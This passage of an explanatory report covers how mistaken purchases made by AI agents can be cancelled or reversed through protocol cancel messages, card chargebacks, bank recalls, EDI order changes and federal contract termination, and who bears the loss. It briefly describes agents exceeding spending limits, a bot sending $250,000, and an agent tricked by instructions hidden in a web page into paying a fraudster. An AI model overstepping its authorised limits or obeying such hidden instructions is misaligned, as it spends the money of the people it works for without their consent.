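Li created these faults, so the rates do not measure how often real orders go wrong. They do show that the supplier has to act. The buyer can attach a key to every order, but the key does nothing unless the supplier's system stores it and checks later requests against it. Zhu and colleagues likewise say that saving a copy of the request on the buyer's side does not make up for a missing check on the supplier's. They add that a retry is no longer safe once the key expires.

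The agent also has to send a key with its first request and reuse that key when it retries. Nearly all the late duplicates that remained in Li's test came from agents that had sent the first request without a key, and in two cases the agent made up a new key for the retry. New keys may be more common elsewhere. According to *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026), an earlier study called Rubicon found them in 29 of 66 recoveries after a crash. The buyer can fix this by having the runtime create and keep the key. *UndoBench* (2026) reports no duplicates in 960 runs in which the receiving servers removed repeats across all 12 test workflows, though some runs failed for other reasons, such as a model producing an unreadable request.

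Even then, the buyer may not know whether it has an order. In tests with lost or late replies, *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) found that the outcome stayed unknown in all 100 trials when software only blocked duplicates, and in none when it also reconciled its records with the receiver's. A key also cannot help with the original mistake in the server order, because it only stops the overpriced purchase from being repeated.

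### What a cancel message does

The protocols that agents use to reach other systems have cancel messages, which ask the other side to stop work. They do not cancel an order, though a manager might reasonably expect them to.

In the revision of 28 July 2026, Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) page lets a client, such as the buyer's agent, cancel a request that it believes is still in progress. Depending on the connection, the client either sends a message with the request's ID or closes the response stream. The server should then stop processing, free its resources and send no response. It may ignore a cancel message if it has already finished, does not recognise the request or cannot cancel it. The page does not instruct the server to undo work already done. If a server has booked the flight and is halfway through booking the hotel when the message arrives, it can stop there,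 leave the flight booked and still comply.

The rules for timeouts can make an unknown outcome worse. Under these rules, a client that gets no response in time should cancel the request, stop waiting and ignore any response that arrives later. Suppose the supplier accepts the server order one second after the buyer's agent gives up. An agent that follows the rules will discard the acceptance, leaving the supplier with an order that the buyer has no record of. The buyer's runtime should therefore query the order's status after a timeout, if the supplier offers a way to do so.

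Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol through which one agent gives tasks to another. The Agentic AI Foundation's list of version 1.0 methods includes CancelTask but no method that reverses a finished task. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* describes CancelTask as "Cancels a task in progress". Google Cloud's *Method* page for its own version adds that, if the agent supports cancellation, the client should expect no more updates, which could leave the buyer knowing less than before about what the supplier's agent had already done. For a service built on the older version 0.3, Vectara's *A2A Protocol* documentation specifies error code 409 for an attempt to cancel a task that has already ended.

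The buyer's agent would have to make a new request to cancel the server order through either protocol, for example by calling a "cancel order" tool with the order number. The supplier decides whether to offer such a tool and how much to charge for its use.

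## How do payment systems hold, stop and return money?

A supplier that accepts a "cancel order" request still has the buyer's $15,000 if the buyer has already paid. The money went through a separate system, which has its own rules about who can stop or return a payment. Cards offer the payer the most protection, including a way to recover money from a supplier that refuses to refund it. Bank transfers and instant payments offer much less, and most blockchain transfers offer none.

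### One card payment

Say the agent paid for the servers with a company card at 9:00 on Tuesday. In the terms used by card networks such as Visa and Mastercard, the supplier is the merchant, the supplier's bank is the acquirer, and the buyer's bank, which issued the card, is the issuer. The network passes messages and money between the two banks.

The payment begins with an authorisation. The merchant's request goes through the acquirer and the network to the issuer, and the approval returns along the same route (Mastercard, *Chargebacks Made Simple Guide*, 2023). The issuer reduces the amount the buyer can spend by $15,000, which Visa (2024) calls an authorisation hold. No money has moved yet, but the supplier knows that the funds are there.

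If the merchant never completes the sale, the hold expires. Visa's *Authorization Framework Will Be Updated To Simplify Authorization Processing Time Frames* (2023) sets the time limits that took effect in the US in April 2024. A merchant has 10 calendar days to complete an online purchase, five for most purchases in person, and 30 for hotels, car rentals and cruises. A merchant that learns earlier that the sale won't go ahead must release the whole hold within 24 hours. Payment software usually calls this release a void. Only the merchant's side can send it, so a buyer that changes its mind has to ask for it.

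Visa's holds already have several features that software would need to manage them without a person. A hold's length depends on the type of sale, and since 2024 the authorisation has included a field with the expected clearing date, which both banks receive. Later messages about the payment must include the identifier that Visa assigned to the first. If the identifiers don't match, the issuer may be unable to connect a release with its hold, and the cardholder's money can stay blocked for longer or be blocked twice. A merchant that forgets about a hold also pays a fee, because Visa charges for an approved authorisation that matches neither a completed sale nor a release.

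When the supplier ships the servers at 17:00, it captures the payment by telling the acquirer to collect the money. The two banks usually clear the payment within a day. The issuer pays the acquirer, the acquirer pays the supplier, and the buyer owes the issuer $15,000. Some card payments combine authorisation and clearing in one message, so there is no hold to void.

After capture, the supplier can send the money back only as a refund, which is compensation in the engineers' sense. If the supplier refuses, the buyer can ask the issuer for a chargeback, a process in which the network's rules decide which bank bears the cost of a disputed payment. Only the issuer can start one. On Mastercard's network, the money can change hands several times:

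1. Mastercard first gives the merchant and the cardholder 72 hours to settle the dispute themselves, as ServiceNow's *Chargeback in Mastercard transaction disputes* explains. The supplier still has the money.
2. If they do not settle, Mastercard takes $15,000 from the acquirer and credits the issuer. The acquirer normally recovers it from the supplier.
3. The acquirer can accept the loss or reject the chargeback with evidence. If it rejects it, the $15,000 goes back to the acquirer.
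4. The issuer can give up or challenge the evidence. If the acquirer ignores the challenge for 30 calendar days, it loses and the money returns to the issuer.
5. If the acquirer rejects the challenge, the issuer can ask Mastercard for a ruling. The acquirer has 10 calendar days to respond. Mastercard then moves the money and can add fees, and the losing bank has 45 days to appeal.

Visa's time limits are similar. Cardholders usually have 120 days to raise a dispute, and banks have 30 days for each response, according to Chargeflow's *Visa Chargeback Dispute Rules, Fees & Time Limits (2026 Playbook)*. In April 2026, Visa announced AI tools that summarise merchants' documents for issuers and fill in acquirers' replies. These should reduce the paperwork, but a contested dispute can still take weeks.

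The buyer also needs a reason that the network recognises. Mastercard accepts disputes over fraud, faulty authorisation, processing errors such as a duplicate charge, and goods that were defective, not as described or never delivered. The server order fits none of these categories well, because the servers arrived and matched the description, and the supplier charged the price the agent had accepted. A claim that the buyer never authorised the payment would be as weak in a card dispute as in court.

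A chargeback would be much more useful if the supplier had offered a cancellation window. If the buyer cancelled in time and the supplier kept the money, the buyer could cite the supplier's own terms and request a chargeback for "credit not processed", a reason Mastercard lists. The card network would in effect be enforcing the window, so the window protects a buyer who pays by card more than one who pays by bank transfer.

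An agent's runtime should not request a refund and a chargeback at the same time, because both might succeed. Mastercard's guide mentions cardholders who receive both. It bars banks from using the network's other dispute procedure, the compliance case, when this happens.

### Bank transfers

In the US, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have enacted, governs most large transfers between businesses. Section 4A-211, reproduced in Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Cancellation and Amendment of Payment Order*, lets a sender cancel a payment order for any reason if the bank gets the message in time to act on it before accepting the order. If the sender and the bank have agreed on a security procedure, the cancellation must pass it unless the bank agrees to the cancellation. A company that gives its agent credentials to send payments should therefore make sure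 someone on duty has the credentials to cancel them.

A bank accepts a payment order when it carries it out, which may be seconds after the order arrives. After that, the sender can cancel it only if the bank agrees or a rule of the transfer system allows cancellation without the bank's agreement, according to BankersOnline's *Reversing a Domestic Wire Transfer* (2006). The sender's bank cannot cancel the transfer on its own, because it must also cancel the order it has already sent to the next bank.

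Once the supplier's bank has accepted the payment, Section 4A-211 allows a cancellation, even if that bank agrees, only if the payment was unauthorised or if the sender mistakenly paid twice, paid someone with no right to the money, or paid too much. Whether the sender paid too much depends on what the recipient was entitled to receive. The contract entitled the supplier to $15,000, so the payment was not too large, even though the manager wanted to spend no more than $10,000. If the agent's runtime had paid the invoice twice, the second payment would qualify for cancellation. A bank that agrees to cancel can charge the sender for its losses and legal fees, whether or not the cancellation succeeds.

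LexisNexis' *Cancellation And Amendment Of Payment Orders* (2019) calls these rules "quite bank-friendly". It discusses a case in which a hacker tricked a Pennsylvania law firm into wiring $580,000 to a client that did not exist. The court based its decision partly on section 4A-211.

The rules are looser for the Automated Clearing House (ACH), the slower US network for payroll and bills. A sender can reverse a mistaken payment within five banking days of settlement without asking the recipient, if the payment was a duplicate or had the wrong recipient, amount or date. The recipient's bank can reject the reversal if the money is no longer in the account. Reversing a payment does not cancel the purchase behind it, so a buyer that took back the $15,000 would still owe it to the supplier and might owe interest.

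### Instant payments and the cancellation request

FedNow, run by the Federal Reserve, and RTP, which belongs to a company owned by large banks, deliver money within seconds at any hour. Neither lets the sender revoke a payment that the recipient's bank has accepted. The sender's bank can ask for the money back, but the recipient's bank, which usually asks its customer first, can refuse.

The European Payments Council's rulebook for SEPA Instant, the scheme for instant euro transfers, is more specific about when a bank can ask for money back. The payer's bank can send a "recall" within 10 banking business days for a duplicate or a technical error, and within 13 months for fraud. For anything else, such as a wrong amount or a change of mind, the payer can have its bank send a request within 13 months, but the recipient has to consent. In both cases the recipient's bank has 15 banking business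 days to answer.

The banks send these requests in a machine-readable format defined by ISO 20022, an international standard for financial messages. The request is called camt.056, and the usual reply is camt.029. A company can start the process from its own software with a related message, camt.055, if its bank supports it.

Suppose a German buyer's runtime pays a French supplier €15,000 by SEPA Instant, gets no reply, and pays again. The buyer's bank sends a camt.056 cancellation request, which identifies the second payment by its original reference, amount and settlement date, and gives the reason code DUPL, for a duplicate. Other codes are TECH for a technical problem, FRAD for fraud, AM09 for a wrong amount, and CUST for a request by the customer. The supplier's bank uses the reference to find the payment and checks whether the request arrived in time and whether the money is still in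 the account. National law and the supplier's contract with its bank determine whether the bank can take the money without asking the supplier.

If the supplier's bank agrees, it sends the €15,000 back as a new payment. If it refuses, it sends a camt.029 message with a code for its reason, for example that the customer said no, the account is closed, or the bank has already returned the money. Other payment systems that use camt.029 also let a bank report that it is still deciding.

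The cancel messages in the Model Context Protocol and A2A only stop unfinished work, whereas a camt.056 concerns a payment that has already gone through. The banks also share a list of reasons, and the scheme sets a deadline for the answer. The buyer's software can use the reason for a refusal to decide what to try next. If the account is closed, for instance, it can stop asking the bank and contact the supplier. But the messages cover only the payment. The supplier's bank does not know whether the supplier has shipped the servers, and a supplier that has shipped them will probably refuse a request marked CUST.

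### A hold imposed by law

A UK bank normally has to get a transfer to the recipient's bank by the end of the next business day, and most transfers arrive within seconds. Since 30 October 2024, the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 have let a payer's bank that suspects fraud delay a domestic payment in sterling until the end of the fourth business day after it received the order. The bank can therefore delay an order received on Monday until the end of Friday.

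To delay a payment, the bank must establish by the end of the next business day that it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. It must also need the time to contact the payer or someone else, such as the police. In most cases it must tell the payer about the delay, the reasons for it, and what it needs from the payer to decide. The bank covers any interest or charges the payer has to pay because of the delay.

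A bank could use this power if a forged invoice or instructions hidden in a web page had tricked an agent into paying a criminal. It could not do so for the server order, because the supplier is honest and the buyer made the mistake. A bank may also find it harder to get an answer from a person within the fourth-day limit when the customer has left its payments to an agent and nobody at the company recognises the payment.

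### Blockchain transfers

On a blockchain, the sender's software signs a transfer and a network of computers records it. Before the network records it, the sender can try to replace it with another transfer that pays a higher fee. Once the record is final, only the recipient can send the money back. The companies that issue the largest dollar stablecoins, which are tokens meant to stay worth one dollar, can freeze a holder's balance, but freezing alone does not return the money to the sender. A program can also hold the money in escrow until a condition is met, but someone has to set this up in advance.

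An agent may also choose how to pay. *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a US Consumer Bankers Association white paper based on a two-day meeting of banks, technology companies, regulators and consumer groups, warns that agents looking for lower costs may use new payment routes outside the card networks. The interchange fees that merchants pay on card sales help fund chargebacks and the networks' promise that cardholders will not have to pay unauthorised charges. A route without these fees may also lack these protections, so a shopper who tells an agent to pay as cheaply as possible could unknowingly give up the right to a chargeback.

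The table compares the options. "Payer" means the person or company whose money it is.

| Method | Time limit | Accepted reasons | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa card, before capture (US) | 10 days online, 5 for most in-person sales, 30 for hotels, car rentals and cruises | Any | The merchant, unless the hold runs out |
| Visa card, after capture | Usually 120 days to dispute | Reasons listed by the network, such as fraud, processing errors or undelivered goods | The issuer to start, then the acquirer or the network |
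| US wire, before the bank accepts the order | Until acceptance | Any | Nobody, if the bank has time to act |
| US wire, after the recipient's bank accepts | None fixed | Unauthorised payment, duplicate, wrong recipient or overpayment | The banks, unless a system rule allows it |
| US ACH reversal | 5 banking days after settlement | Duplicate, or wrong recipient, amount or date | Nobody, but it can fail if the money has gone |
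| FedNow and RTP | No right to revoke after acceptance | The payer's bank can ask for any reason | The recipient's bank, usually after asking the recipient |
| SEPA Instant, recall by the bank | 10 banking business days, or 13 months for fraud | Duplicate, technical error or fraud | The recipient's bank, and in some cases the recipient |
| SEPA Instant, request by the payer | 13 months | Any other | The recipient |
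| Blockchain | Until the network records the transfer | Any | Nobody before then, only the recipient afterwards |

In most rows, a payer who simply regrets a completed payment needs the recipient's consent to get the money back. The systems more readily reverse duplicates, wrong account numbers and fraud, which a bank can often establish from its own records or a police report. Neither source would show that an agent had paid the right supplier the agreed price for the wrong thing.

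### When an agent exceeds its instructions

Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) describes an AI trading bot that sent $250,000 instead of a small tip, and reports that users are responsible for such mistakes. For US consumers' bank accounts and cards, responsibility depends mainly on whether the law treats the payment as unauthorised.

Suppose a shopper tells an agent to buy a laptop for under $500, and it buys one for $900 with a debit card. Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, applies. A consumer who reports an unauthorised transfer within two business days loses at most $50. The limit rises to $500 for later reports, and if the consumer doesn't report the transfer within 60 days of the bank statement, there is no limit on losses from transfers made after that deadline. The bank has to prove that a transfer was authorised. According to Consumer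 Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, it must also have given the consumer certain information before it can hold them liable for any loss.

But the older text of the regulation, in Chan Robles' *12 C.F.R. Part 205*, does not count a transfer as unauthorised if it was made by "a person who was furnished the access device" by the consumer, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which now administers the regulation, defines an access device as a "card, code, or other means of access" to the account. If giving the agent a card number counts as furnishing an access device, the shopper could be liable for the full $900.

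The CFPB's official commentary applies this to family members and co-workers who spend more than the consumer allowed, according to Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026). The consumer stays liable until they notify the bank. A shopper who lowers the limit in the agent's settings has not notified the bank, just as the manager in the server order had not notified the supplier.

Lawyers and banks differ on whether the same rule applies to software. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), by the US law firm Goodwin, treats it as largely settled that a customer who gives credentials to a human or an AI is responsible for what either does with them, unless the customer told the bank that they had revoked access or the bank broke its own security procedures. The Consumer Bankers Association considers the question open, and in November 2026 Chargeflow found no CFPB rule or guidance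 on AI agents.

The doubt arises because "person" in the regulation covers people and organisations but not software. This probably does not help the shopper much, because the company that runs the agent is an organisation and the shopper gave it the card number. If the agent is instead the shopper's own tool, the shopper made the payment and it was authorised from the start. Goodwin's reading therefore seems more likely to be right for an agent that makes a mistake. A hijacked agent is different, because the exclusion does not apply when a thief or fraudster obtained the means of access.

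The law firm Dickinson Bradshaw (2026) sees more risk for the banks. It warns that they may unintentionally end up covering the cost of agents' mistakes, because Regulation E also requires them to deal with "incorrect" transfers. This argument looks weaker, since a bank that paid exactly what the agent requested made no mistake itself. Part of the liability could instead fall on AI companies. The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* define "financial institution" to include any company that issues an access device and agrees with a consumer to provide transfers. An AI company that gave users its own payment credential might meet this definition and would then have to investigate their complaints.

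Congress could also settle the question by changing a few words. In a bill on payment scams that Alston & Bird (2024) summarise, the exclusion covers only a "natural person" to whom the consumer gave access. An AI agent is not a natural person, so its overspending might count as unauthorised under that wording, although the bill's drafters may not have had agents in mind.

If the shopper used a credit card, Regulation Z limits their loss from unauthorised use to $50 or the amount spent before they notified the issuer, whichever is less. But a purchase counts as authorised if the buyer had "actual, implied, or apparent authority", and apparent authority depends on how things look to outsiders. An agent that has the shopper's card details with the shopper's consent looks authorised to the merchant.

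The shopper must also not have benefited from the purchase. The Consumer Bankers Association cites a Connecticut case in which a cardholder had accepted $25 a month to let someone else use the account. The court held that the cardholder had benefited and so could not claim unauthorised use. A shopper who starts using the $900 laptop may therefore be unable to dispute the charge as unauthorised.

Regulation Z also lets consumers dispute billing errors. The shopper has to write to the issuer within 60 days of the first statement that shows the charge. The issuer then has two billing cycles, and no more than 90 days, to resolve the dispute, and the shopper can withhold the disputed amount in the meantime. Billing errors include unauthorised charges, goods not delivered as agreed, and missing refunds. If a laptop arrives as described at the listed price, the charge is a billing error only if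 the purchase was unauthorised, so the same problem arises again.

The company that ordered the servers could use very few of these protections. Regulation E and the billing-error rules protect only consumers, though Regulation Z's limit on unauthorised use also covers business cards. The company would depend on its contract with the bank and on the card network's rules.

### Positions in late 2026

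Visa's answer is the clearest, and it favours banks and merchants. According to Chargeflow, Visa's rules of 24 October 2026 make the cardholder responsible for any action by an "Agentic Payment Provider", Visa's term for a company whose agent makes payments. The provider must also get the cardholder's consent before storing a card, buy only according to the cardholder's criteria, put an expiry date on the instructions, and keep order confirmations available for at least 120 days. In the laptop example, the provider would have broken these rules by ignoring the $500 limit, and Visa could disqualify it. But the rules add no new way to dispute the charge, so the shopper may still have to pay.

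Mastercard requires clear evidence of what the user wanted, secure credentials and an agent that others can verify, but Chargeflow found nothing in Mastercard's published principles about who is liable. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* describes American Express as the only credit card provider that protects customers against incorrect purchases by AI.

The banks' trade association does not argue that customers should bear these losses. It expects many of them to turn to their bank for help anyway, and it prefers private rules that would bind AI developers, merchants and banks over new legislation. Some banks' contracts already address who bears the losses. PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reports that California is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting liability to customers who let AI agents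 into their accounts.

Merchants mostly want to avoid paying for a mistake they could not see. If an agent orders 500 apples instead of five, as in one of the Consumer Bankers Association's examples, the merchant may face a return or a chargeback for an order it filled correctly. Chargeflow, which sells dispute services to merchants, advises them to keep a signed record of the customer's consent and to mark every order that came from an agent. It expects disputes over wrong items to fall between "not as described" claims and ordinary buyer's regret.

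Some officials and commentators argue for shifting the loss to the AI provider. At a banking conference in November 2026, a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI companies should pay when their software exceeds its instructions, as PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, summarises the principle: "Authorization to spend is not authorization to judge." The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose concern is slowing adoption, took a related position in March 2026, when it asked the CFPB to make sure that consumers who use an approved agent keep their right to have errors corrected.

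The New York attorney's position makes sense for a case like the laptop. The provider received the $500 limit and built the software that exceeded it, while the bank and the merchant saw only a $900 order. It is harder to apply the position to an instruction like "find the best laptop", where the shopper and the provider could disagree about what "best" meant. Providers would also raise prices to cover the cost or tighten limits on what their agents may buy. Without a change in the rules, few shoppers are likely to recover the money from a provider. Participants at the bankers' meeting doubted that many consumers could bring small claims, given the legal costs and the arbitration clauses in most online terms.

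All of these approaches need evidence of what the shopper asked for. The panel in November heard that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. Signed records of the shopper's instructions, such as those in Google's Agent Payments Protocol, could provide that evidence, but they might equally prove that the shopper had approved the purchase.

Governments have not settled the matter either. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, said in September 2026 that it was not the time for new laws on AI agents, but warned companies against using agents to escape blame. The UK Treasury asked whether payment law on consent and liability needs to change, but had not published its response by mid-November.

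For now, some products avoid the question by asking the user to approve each payment. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, which launched in the US on 13 November 2026, requires biometric approval, such as a face scan. That gives the shopper a last chance to notice a $900 price, but a shopper who approves it will find it very hard to claim later that the payment was unauthorised. OpenAI plans to add spending limits and pre-approved purchases, which would let the agent buy without this check.

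## How do purchase orders and procurement contracts handle cancellation?

Companies often buy from each other on credit. The buyer sends a purchase order, which lists the goods, price and delivery date, and pays the supplier's invoice perhaps 30 days after delivery. Suppose the company in the server order had bought on these terms, and the manager noticed the mistake before the invoice fell due. The company would still have the $15,000 in its account and would not need a refund or chargeback. But refusing to pay would not cancel the order, and the company would still owe the money unless the supplier agreed to cancel or the contract gave the company the right to.

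### From purchase order to invoice

Large companies usually exchange orders through electronic data interchange (EDI), in which one company's software sends structured messages that another's can read. X12 is the main family of message standards in North America, and EDIFACT, a United Nations standard, is more common elsewhere. Universal Business Language (UBL) is a newer family from OASIS. Peppol, a network that many European public bodies and their suppliers use, has its own version of UBL.

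| Step | X12 | EDIFACT | UBL and Peppol | Can the buyer still withdraw? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer sends the order | 850 | ORDERS | Order | Usually freely, until the supplier accepts |
| The supplier accepts | 855 | ORDRSP | Order Response | Only with consent or under a contract term |
| The buyer asks to change or cancel | 860 | ORDCHG | Order Change, Order Cancellation | The supplier decides, and may charge |
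| The supplier answers the request | 865 | ORDRSP | Order Response | If the answer is no, the order stands |
| The supplier ships | 856 | DESADV | Despatch Advice | The buyer has to arrange a return, often at its own cost |
| The supplier invoices | 810 | INVOIC | Invoice | The buyer owes the price unless the supplier agrees to a credit |

An ORDCHG message can either change an order or cancel all of it, depending on a code at the top of the message. UBL has separate messages for changing and cancelling an order.

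Contract law decides exactly when an order becomes binding, but US federal purchasing rules show how a buyer can withdraw one before then. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *13.004 Legal effect of quotations*, an agency that orders from a supplier's quotation is making an offer, which it can withdraw by written notice until the supplier accepts. The supplier can accept by sending a notice, delivering the goods, or getting far enough with the work, so the agency may lose its right to withdraw without knowing it.

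Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *13.302-4 Termination or cancellation of purchase orders*, if the supplier has not accepted a purchase order in writing, the agency sends a cancellation and asks the supplier to agree to it. If the supplier agrees and claims no costs, the order is cancelled and neither side owes anything. If the supplier refuses, or claims it has already spent money on the order, the agency must treat the cancellation as a termination and may have to pay.

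In the server order, the two agents had settled the price before anyone sent a purchase order, so the free period was probably over by then.

### Must the supplier accept a cancellation?

None of these message standards obliges a supplier to accept a cancellation; at most, the supplier has to answer. OpenPeppol's *Advanced Ordering* is the clearest on this. A buyer may cancel an order before the supplier has prepared it for delivery, and the two may also have agreed on a deadline. The supplier then accepts the cancellation or rejects it, in which case the delivery goes ahead.

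Suppliers have more freedom to cancel than buyers do. A supplier can cancel an order it has already confirmed, for example because it lacks capacity, by sending a response that rejects every line. The buyer "must confirm the reception of the cancellation" and cannot reject it. The buyer will not get the goods, though it may still have a claim for breach of contract.

The buyer's chance to cancel may last only minutes, because suppliers can automate approval and picking, which OpenPeppol lists among the benefits for them.

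Peppol's order change and cancellation messages are optional, according to OpenPeppol's *BIS for Advanced ordering is now released*, so some suppliers may not be able to receive a cancellation. A buyer's agent could place an order with such a supplier through Peppol in seconds, but someone would have to phone or e-mail to cancel it. The agent's runtime should check which messages a supplier accepts before sending the order.

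In X12, the buyer's 860 message is likewise a request. ECGrid's *Walmart 860* (2023), a specification for companies that trade with Walmart, defines it as a way to ask for a change or to confirm one that the seller proposed. The seller answers with an 865, which can accept, reject or modify the order, as X12's *Purchase Order Change Acknowledgment/Request* explains. X12's own examples, in which an invented aerospace company asks a supplier to change three lines of an order, show how easily software could misread the answer:

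- **AK, acknowledged.** The supplier has processed the request but has not accepted it. In X12's *Example 06*, it still has to send another 865 that accepts the change or proposes a different one. An agent that treated any reply as a yes would get this wrong.
- **RJ, rejected without detail.** In X12's *Example 02*, the supplier then expects either a revised request or an 850 that cancels the order. The buyer has to act again, and the message does not tell it what was wrong with the first request.
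- **RD, rejected with detail.** In X12's *Example 04*, the supplier rejects the request because the three lines had already been deleted. If the buyer had been trying to cancel those lines, this "no" would mean that it already had what it wanted.

Big buyers can limit how a supplier can respond. *X12 865 Purchase Order Change Acknowledgment/Request*, a guide to the 865 published by the EDI company Stedi, only lets a supplier accept the order or accept it with a different unit cost, so a supplier that wanted to refuse would have to do so some other way.

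Ordering software can also add steps to a cancellation. In a product from ABSS, a cancellation is complete only when the seller accepts it, even if the seller rejected the order and the buyer agreed to the rejection. If the seller's staff overlook this last step, an order that neither side wants could stay open in the system.

These messages are less useful to an agent than the cancellation requests banks exchange for instant euro payments, which have reason codes and a deadline for the answer. A UBL cancellation gives its reason as free text and has no field for a fee, and neither X12 nor Peppol sets a deadline for the supplier's answer. Companies are meant to settle these points in a contract. OpenPeppol assumes the buyer and supplier already have a contract with general conditions for ordering, but an agent buying from a supplier for the first time may not have one.

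### Cancellation charges and non-cancellable orders

Many supply contracts let a buyer cancel for a charge that rises as delivery gets closer. An invented schedule for the $15,000 servers might look like this:

| When the supplier receives the cancellation | Charge | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10 days before shipping | None | $0 |
| 4 to 10 days before | 10% | $1,500 |
| 3 days before or later | 30% | $4,500 |
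| After shipping | No right to cancel | The full price, unless the supplier accepts a return |

The cancellation charge rises roughly as the supplier comes to rely more on the order. A late cancellation may not be worth it for the buyer. If the buyer pays $4,500 to cancel and then spends its intended $10,000 on a smaller order, it has spent $14,500, and keeping all the servers would have cost $500 more.

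Both sides can check a date. A charge based on the stage of work would match the supplier's losses better, but the buyer would have to trust the supplier about which stage it had reached. Dates stop working when suppliers are fast. If the servers ship the day after the order, as in the earlier timetable, the 30% charge applies from the start. A date can also be ambiguous. Peppol's date format excludes time zones, so unless the parties add a time with a zone, a deadline of 9 October could end nine hours later for a buyer in California than for a supplier in Germany.

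Some orders allow no cancellation. Electronics distributors often mark parts they order specially for one customer as "non-cancellable, non-returnable", because nobody else is likely to buy them. The buyer can still resell the parts or ask the distributor for an exception, but it has no right to cancel, even for a fee. An agent's runtime should get approval before sending such an order, much as it should before e-mailing an outsider.

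A buyer may have more control over cancellation terms than it realises. In Peppol, the buyer's own terms and conditions apply unless the order refers to a framework agreement. A company could therefore add a 48-hour cancellation window to its standard terms before it lets an agent send orders, though suppliers could refuse orders on those terms or charge more for them.

### Termination for convenience

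US federal agencies have a much stronger right to cancel, called termination for convenience. Their contracts normally let them end the work when this is in the government's interest, even if the supplier has done nothing wrong, as long as they pay for what the supplier has done so far. A private buyer can do the same only if its contract includes a similar clause.

When an agency terminates an order for ordinary commercial goods, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *12.403 Termination* requires it to pay the percentage of the price that matches the percentage of work done, plus any charges that the supplier can show resulted directly from the termination. Suppose an agency had placed the $15,000 server order and terminated it after the subcontractor fitted the extra memory. If the two sides agree that 20% of the work was done, the agency owes $3,000. If removing the memory costs another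 $500, the agency owes $3,500 in all. The supplier can prove the $500 from its usual records, and the termination alone doesn't give the agency a right to audit them.

The hard part is agreeing on the 20%. A supplier that took finished servers off a shelf has arguably done almost none of the work, even if it turned away another customer who wanted them.

Goods that a supplier makes specially for the government have a longer formula, set out in the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *52.249-2 Termination for Convenience of the Government (Fixed-Price)* (2012). Suppose an agency orders ten custom machines for $1 million. The supplier delivers three, the agency pays $300,000 for them, and then it terminates the other seven. With invented costs, the settlement might be:

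| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| The supplier's costs for unfinished work on the seven machines | $200,000 |
| Profit on that work, if the government's contracting officer finds 10% fair | $20,000 |
| Settlements with subcontractors | $50,000 |
| Accounting, storage and other costs of settling | $15,000 |
| Less the value of parts that the supplier keeps or sells | −$30,000 |
| **The agency pays** | **$255,000** |

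The agency has now spent $555,000 on three machines and perhaps some unfinished parts, which it can ask the supplier to hand over. The supplier gets no profit on work it didn't do. The settlement, before credits and excluding the $15,000 for settling, cannot exceed the $700,000 that remained of the contract price. Here it is $270,000.

A supplier that would have lost money on the contract gets less, so it still bears part of that loss. Suppose all ten machines would have cost it $1.25 million. Under the revised rules in *FAR Overhaul*, the agency allows no profit and multiplies the $250,000 of work and subcontractor costs by the ratio of the contract price to the total cost. That ratio is $1 million ÷ $1.25 million, or 0.8, which reduces the $250,000 to $200,000. After adding the $15,000 and subtracting the $30,000, the agency pays $185,000.

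Several of the detailed rules deal with problems that an agent's owner would also face:

- The supplier has to stop work and end the related subcontracts, which the buyer in the server order could not do itself. If the supplier forgot to put a termination clause in a subcontract, the government does not pay more as a result.
- A termination notice can cross with a shipment. If the supplier finished or shipped the goods before it received the notice, the agency can withdraw the notice. An electronic notice has to go through a system that can confirm receipt.
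- An agency that changes its mind again can reinstate the contract only if it still needs the goods and the supplier agrees in writing. A mistaken cancellation may therefore be as hard to reverse as a mistaken order.
- Agencies should not normally terminate when the remaining work is worth less than $5,000.

An agency can send a termination notice in seconds, but under the 2012 clause the supplier has up to a year to submit its settlement proposal. In June 2026, the FAR Council, which oversees the regulation, proposed cutting this to 90 days. Inside Government Contracts' *FAR Council Proposes 90 Day Deadline for Termination Settlement Proposals* (2026) explains that the recommended deadline for subcontractors would fall from six months to 30 days, while the amount of information required would stay the same. It warns that suppliers might pad their claims with estimates because they would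 not yet know what their subcontractors were owed. Suppliers spend the time collecting costs from a chain of companies, and faster messages would not shorten that work unless every company kept its records up to date.

These rules also have more than one current version. The examples for the $15,000 order and the settlement clause use the codified regulation, as it stood in March 2026. But agencies have been adopting the overhauled text through "class deviations", which allow them to depart from the codified version. The Department of Homeland Security has done this for the part on terminations. Under DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 12*, defence contracting officers have used the new part on commercial goods since 1 February 2026. That part has separate sections for cancellations and terminations, as Schwabe's *Part 12* (2025) shows.

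Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026) reported in June that the final rules were widely expected to take effect in 2026. But in September the Council was still proposing changes to the rules on commercial goods and small purchases, according to Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*. Old contracts can also keep old rules, because the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *52.249-1 Termination for Convenience of the Government (Fixed-Price) (Short Form)* (1984) settles payment under the version of the Regulation in force on the date of the contract. Software would therefore need the agency, the type of goods and the contract date to choose a settlement formula.

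### The standstill period

In European public procurement, a public body that has chosen a winner for a larger contract usually has to wait before signing. The main purpose of this standstill period is to let losing bidders challenge the decision while a court can still stop the contract.

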